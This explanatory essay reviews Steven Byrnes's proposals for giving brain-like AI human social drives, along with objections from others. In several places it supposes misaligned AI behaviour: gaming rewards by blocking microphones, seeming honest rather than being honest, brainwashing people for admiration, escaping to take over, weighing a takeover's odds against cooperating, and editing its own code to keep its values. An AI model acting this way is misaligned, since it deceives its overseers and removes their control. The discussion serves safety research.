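In *Mammalian Value Systems* (2017), Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested that human values consist of emotional drives shared with other mammals, together with human intelligence and thousands of years of culture. For the drives, they drew on Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven basic emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play.

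This gives AI researchers a reason to study animals, which Sarma and Hay proposed as a research direction, not a design. But the seven systems are even less specific than Rolls's table of rewards. "Care" could cover everything from licking a pup to paying for a child's education. A programmer would probably want to leave out the rage system, and would still need to know what triggers care and how it weighs against the other systems.

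In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, called for AI with "maternal instincts". He told a conference in Las Vegas that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to build such instincts. At the same conference, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with this framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

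Hinton's example shows that a powerful creature can care for a weak one, but he specifies less than Sarma and Hay do. A programmer might start with an infant's crying, which Rolls lists as a punisher, but a machine that only disliked the sound could block its microphones. To avoid this, the reward would have to respond to the machine's belief that the baby is unhappy, so maternal instincts need the same thought-reading machinery as Byrnes's plan. Byrnes thinks the engineering behind love is not very different from that behind sympathy and approval, so a separate maternal drive would add little.

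The designers would also have to decide whom the machine should care about. Byrnes worries that it might leave out some people, or might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He has no neat solution. If the machine's detector for people kept learning from reward, it might learn to exploit mistakes in the reward, but if the designers froze it, it might misjudge cases it wasn't trained on.

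Even a perfect copy of a mother's love for her baby might be unwelcome in a machine, because mothers overrule babies. Adults would want the machine to treat them more the way a mother treats her grown-up children, and nobody has worked out how the maternal drive changes as a child grows up.

### Why ignorance might delay only the friendly machine

Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need some innate drives to become intelligent but could do without most of the human ones. It would probably need curiosity, at least until it had learned that new information is useful. It might also need an urge to attend to people or language, because a machine with only curiosity could spend forever finding patterns in clouds. He doesn't think it would need compassion or guilt. As evidence, he cites people he calls high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and answer ethical questions correctly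 but are not motivated by ethics.

If he is right, a company could build a very capable AI by combining the brain's learning algorithm with a reward for increasing the company's bank balance. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls AI with inhuman and dangerous motivations "the default expected outcome". He thinks researchers could plausibly understand the learning subsystem well enough to build such an AI within a decade or two, though it could take longer.

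They could do this without learning much about innate rewards. As *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* points out, an experimenter who wants to know how rats learn needs only one thing they like and one they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. The cell atlases also suggest that the learning subsystem would be easier to copy, since the cortex largely repeats the same cell types. So not knowing how the social drives work would delay a friendly machine but not a dangerous one. Byrnes wants a research field devoted to designing reward functions, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) lists this among his priorities.

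Sociopaths are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they grew up among people who talked to them and taught them. Byrnes also says they have some social drives, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. A learner with no interest in people might never pick up language. In that case, a machine would need part of the human social reward function to be competent, and ignorance of that part would delay the building of a dangerous machine too. But an interest in people doesn't have to be kind, and developers could probably avoid the problem by training the machine on text. So the asymmetry probably holds for compassion, even if not for every social drive.

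### Status and pride

People who have these drives have fought wars and kept slaves. A reader of one of Byrnes's essays remarked that most of history looks full of ruthlessness. Byrnes answers this sort of objection by saying that he doesn't want an exact copy of the human drives, and that designers could leave out the worst parts.

If Byrnes's theory is right, a programmer could leave out spite but could not remove status-seeking and keep norm-following. According to Byrnes, people seek status, want credit and follow norms because of the same Approval Reward. A superintelligence that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

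Byrnes's answer is to influence what the machine takes pride in. Someone might become a proud wine connoisseur because people he admires love wine. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who know about it, and then enjoy being the kind of person they would admire. Byrnes prefers the second route. He would give the machine an innate dislike of confusion and pleasure in understanding, and hope that it came to take pride in being honest and clear.

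Byrnes fears that if the machine instead copied whatever a particular person admired, it would learn to seem honest rather than to be honest. Seeming honest is easier to learn, because people react at once to how honest someone seems. He uses the route he prefers to explain his own scruples about honesty, and he admits that it sounds convoluted. He is also unsure how liking something turns into pride in it, so the plan now relies on a mechanism that his theory doesn't fully describe.

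Byrnes imagines a machine that would read everything, work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI, and tell people what it had found, however unwelcome. It would do this badly if it cared too little about the future, but if it cared too much, it might escape and take over the job of protecting the world. Byrnes calls this his favourite plan but expects it to fail, partly because people might not believe the machine.

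### Kindness without equals

Human kindness developed among people who could usually punish one another. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to be dishonest, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. A superintelligence might plan so well that it could not conceive of being caught, and so it might never picture this or feel that shame. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on how serious this problem is, and in his July notes he presents both sides as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist.

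The optimist points out that people also try to live up to judges who can't react, such as a cartoon character. Even a very powerful person can't brainwash a cartoon character into approving of him. Byrnes notices that he worries about lies the other person wouldn't mind, but will happily annoy people by disagreeing with them in public. This suggests that pride in honesty matters more to him than fear of exposure.

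The pessimist replies that people start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so pride may need occasional real disapproval. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, remained fairly humble. But one example is weak evidence, and Lee's power was never absolute. A comparison of many rulers would be better evidence, though even the most powerful depended on other people to carry out their orders.

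Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in the right kind of mind. A machine might also fail more slowly, by keeping to society's norms while gradually shifting them until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. The optimist thinks that a machine that cared about the norms would notice this and stop. That seems reasonable if the machine thinks far ahead about its own influence, which its designers would also have to ensure.

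Another critic thinks Byrnes overestimates how much human nature contributes to good behavior. The critic argues that people behave well largely because societies change their rules when people start to gain from cheating. For example, if students use AI to cheat, schools can make them work under supervision. Byrnes thinks this underestimates how much most people want to fit in. If the critic is right, copying human drives would leave out much of what keeps people honest, and nobody could impose the missing rules on a machine more powerful than every institution.

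### Upbringing and adult values

Byrnes thinks a machine would need both suitable innate drives and suitable experience to become kind. Some people hope that being raised by a loving family would be enough, but he points out that people have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries. The animals received plenty of affection but lacked the innate drives that shape how a child responds to it.

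Jilk and colleagues proposed such a combination in 2017, in which researchers would reverse-engineer the human drives, install them in a machine, and then raise it among people. Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably provide the right experience, though he doubts that it is necessary. But one of the 2017 group has since decided the approach is inadequate. He thinks the drives will probably be too hard to copy, and that even real people behave well only in the kind of society they are used to. A machine without a body might also lack some of the feelings that sympathy draws on, and Byrnes isn't sure whether such a machine would need human-like emotions itself.

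A deeper objection is that reward may not closely determine adult values. Beren Millidge argues that people's values are largely concepts absorbed through language and culture. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, holds that reward builds up many separate values during learning, each active in certain situations, and that the adult then pursues those values rather than reward itself. For example, a woman may refuse an addictive drug precisely because it would be rewarding, since her other values might not survive the addiction.

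If this is how values generally work, two machines with the same reward function could develop very different ones. A machine that learned kindness early might protect it against flaws in its reward function, but a machine might protect harmful values it learned early just as well.

Byrnes accepts the drug example but disagrees that most early values last. Parents can shape a child's behaviour at home, he says, but children who move to a distant city often settle into habits that suit them better. A brain-like AI would keep learning after its training, so he expects its innate drives and the real world to shape its values more than its training does.

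Byrnes makes large exceptions, however. People from different cultures often keep different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in childhood can do lasting harm. An AI could also edit its own code to preserve its early values, or do something irreversible before those values could change. So even if Byrnes is right about most people, Millidge and the shard theorists could be right about the AIs that matter most. Designers would then need to understand how values form during learning at least as well as they understood the reward function.

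### Doing without human drives

Some of Byrnes's readers would rather not copy human drives at all. One favours a proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to make AI averse to risk. Suppose a machine would get a satisfaction of 1 from complete control of the world and 0 from a failed takeover, and that a takeover would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Attempting one would give it an average satisfaction of 0.8. If extra resources soon stopped mattering much to it, a modest guaranteed payment for cooperating might give it 0.9, so it would do better to cooperate even if it didn't care about anyone.

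Byrnes objects that the payment matters only while people control the machine's resources, since a machine that could run its own businesses would not need the money. While people still had to approve its plans, the machine might do better by offering plans they liked than plans that worked. The reader accepted that the flaw was real but still thought the approach could succeed, partly because he expected people to hand such decisions over to AI anyway.

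Language models are a more serious alternative, since they already exist and mostly behave decently. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about some result. He thinks the search tends to make an AI ruthless, while imitation doesn't. In the title of a July 2026 post, he says that language models "are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning".

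Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to be enough for superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans invented writing, science and industry in about that time, starting with only their brains and their surroundings. To do the same, the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to judge ideas by their results, and that over the centuries what they learned this way would replace what they had learned from human text. A few new discoveries by language models wouldn't refute him, because his claim is about progress that builds on itself without human help.

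A commenter replies that people also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts usually stop them from becoming ruthless, so a model that had picked up similar instincts from text might keep them as it learned. The commenter also suspects that people who could remember only an hour at a time might still invent a great deal if they took obsessive notes, and that a language model could do something similar. Byrnes answers that a model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate how Joe learns well enough to learn an entirely new subject the same way.

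Developers could test a small part of this disagreement by letting a language model learn for months from the results of its own work, with no new human text. They would measure whether it became less honest when nothing suggested that anyone was checking. If it stayed honest, researchers would have less need to know how the brain produces honesty in people. If its honesty steadily declined, Byrnes's plan would look more necessary, but it would still be just as hard to carry out.
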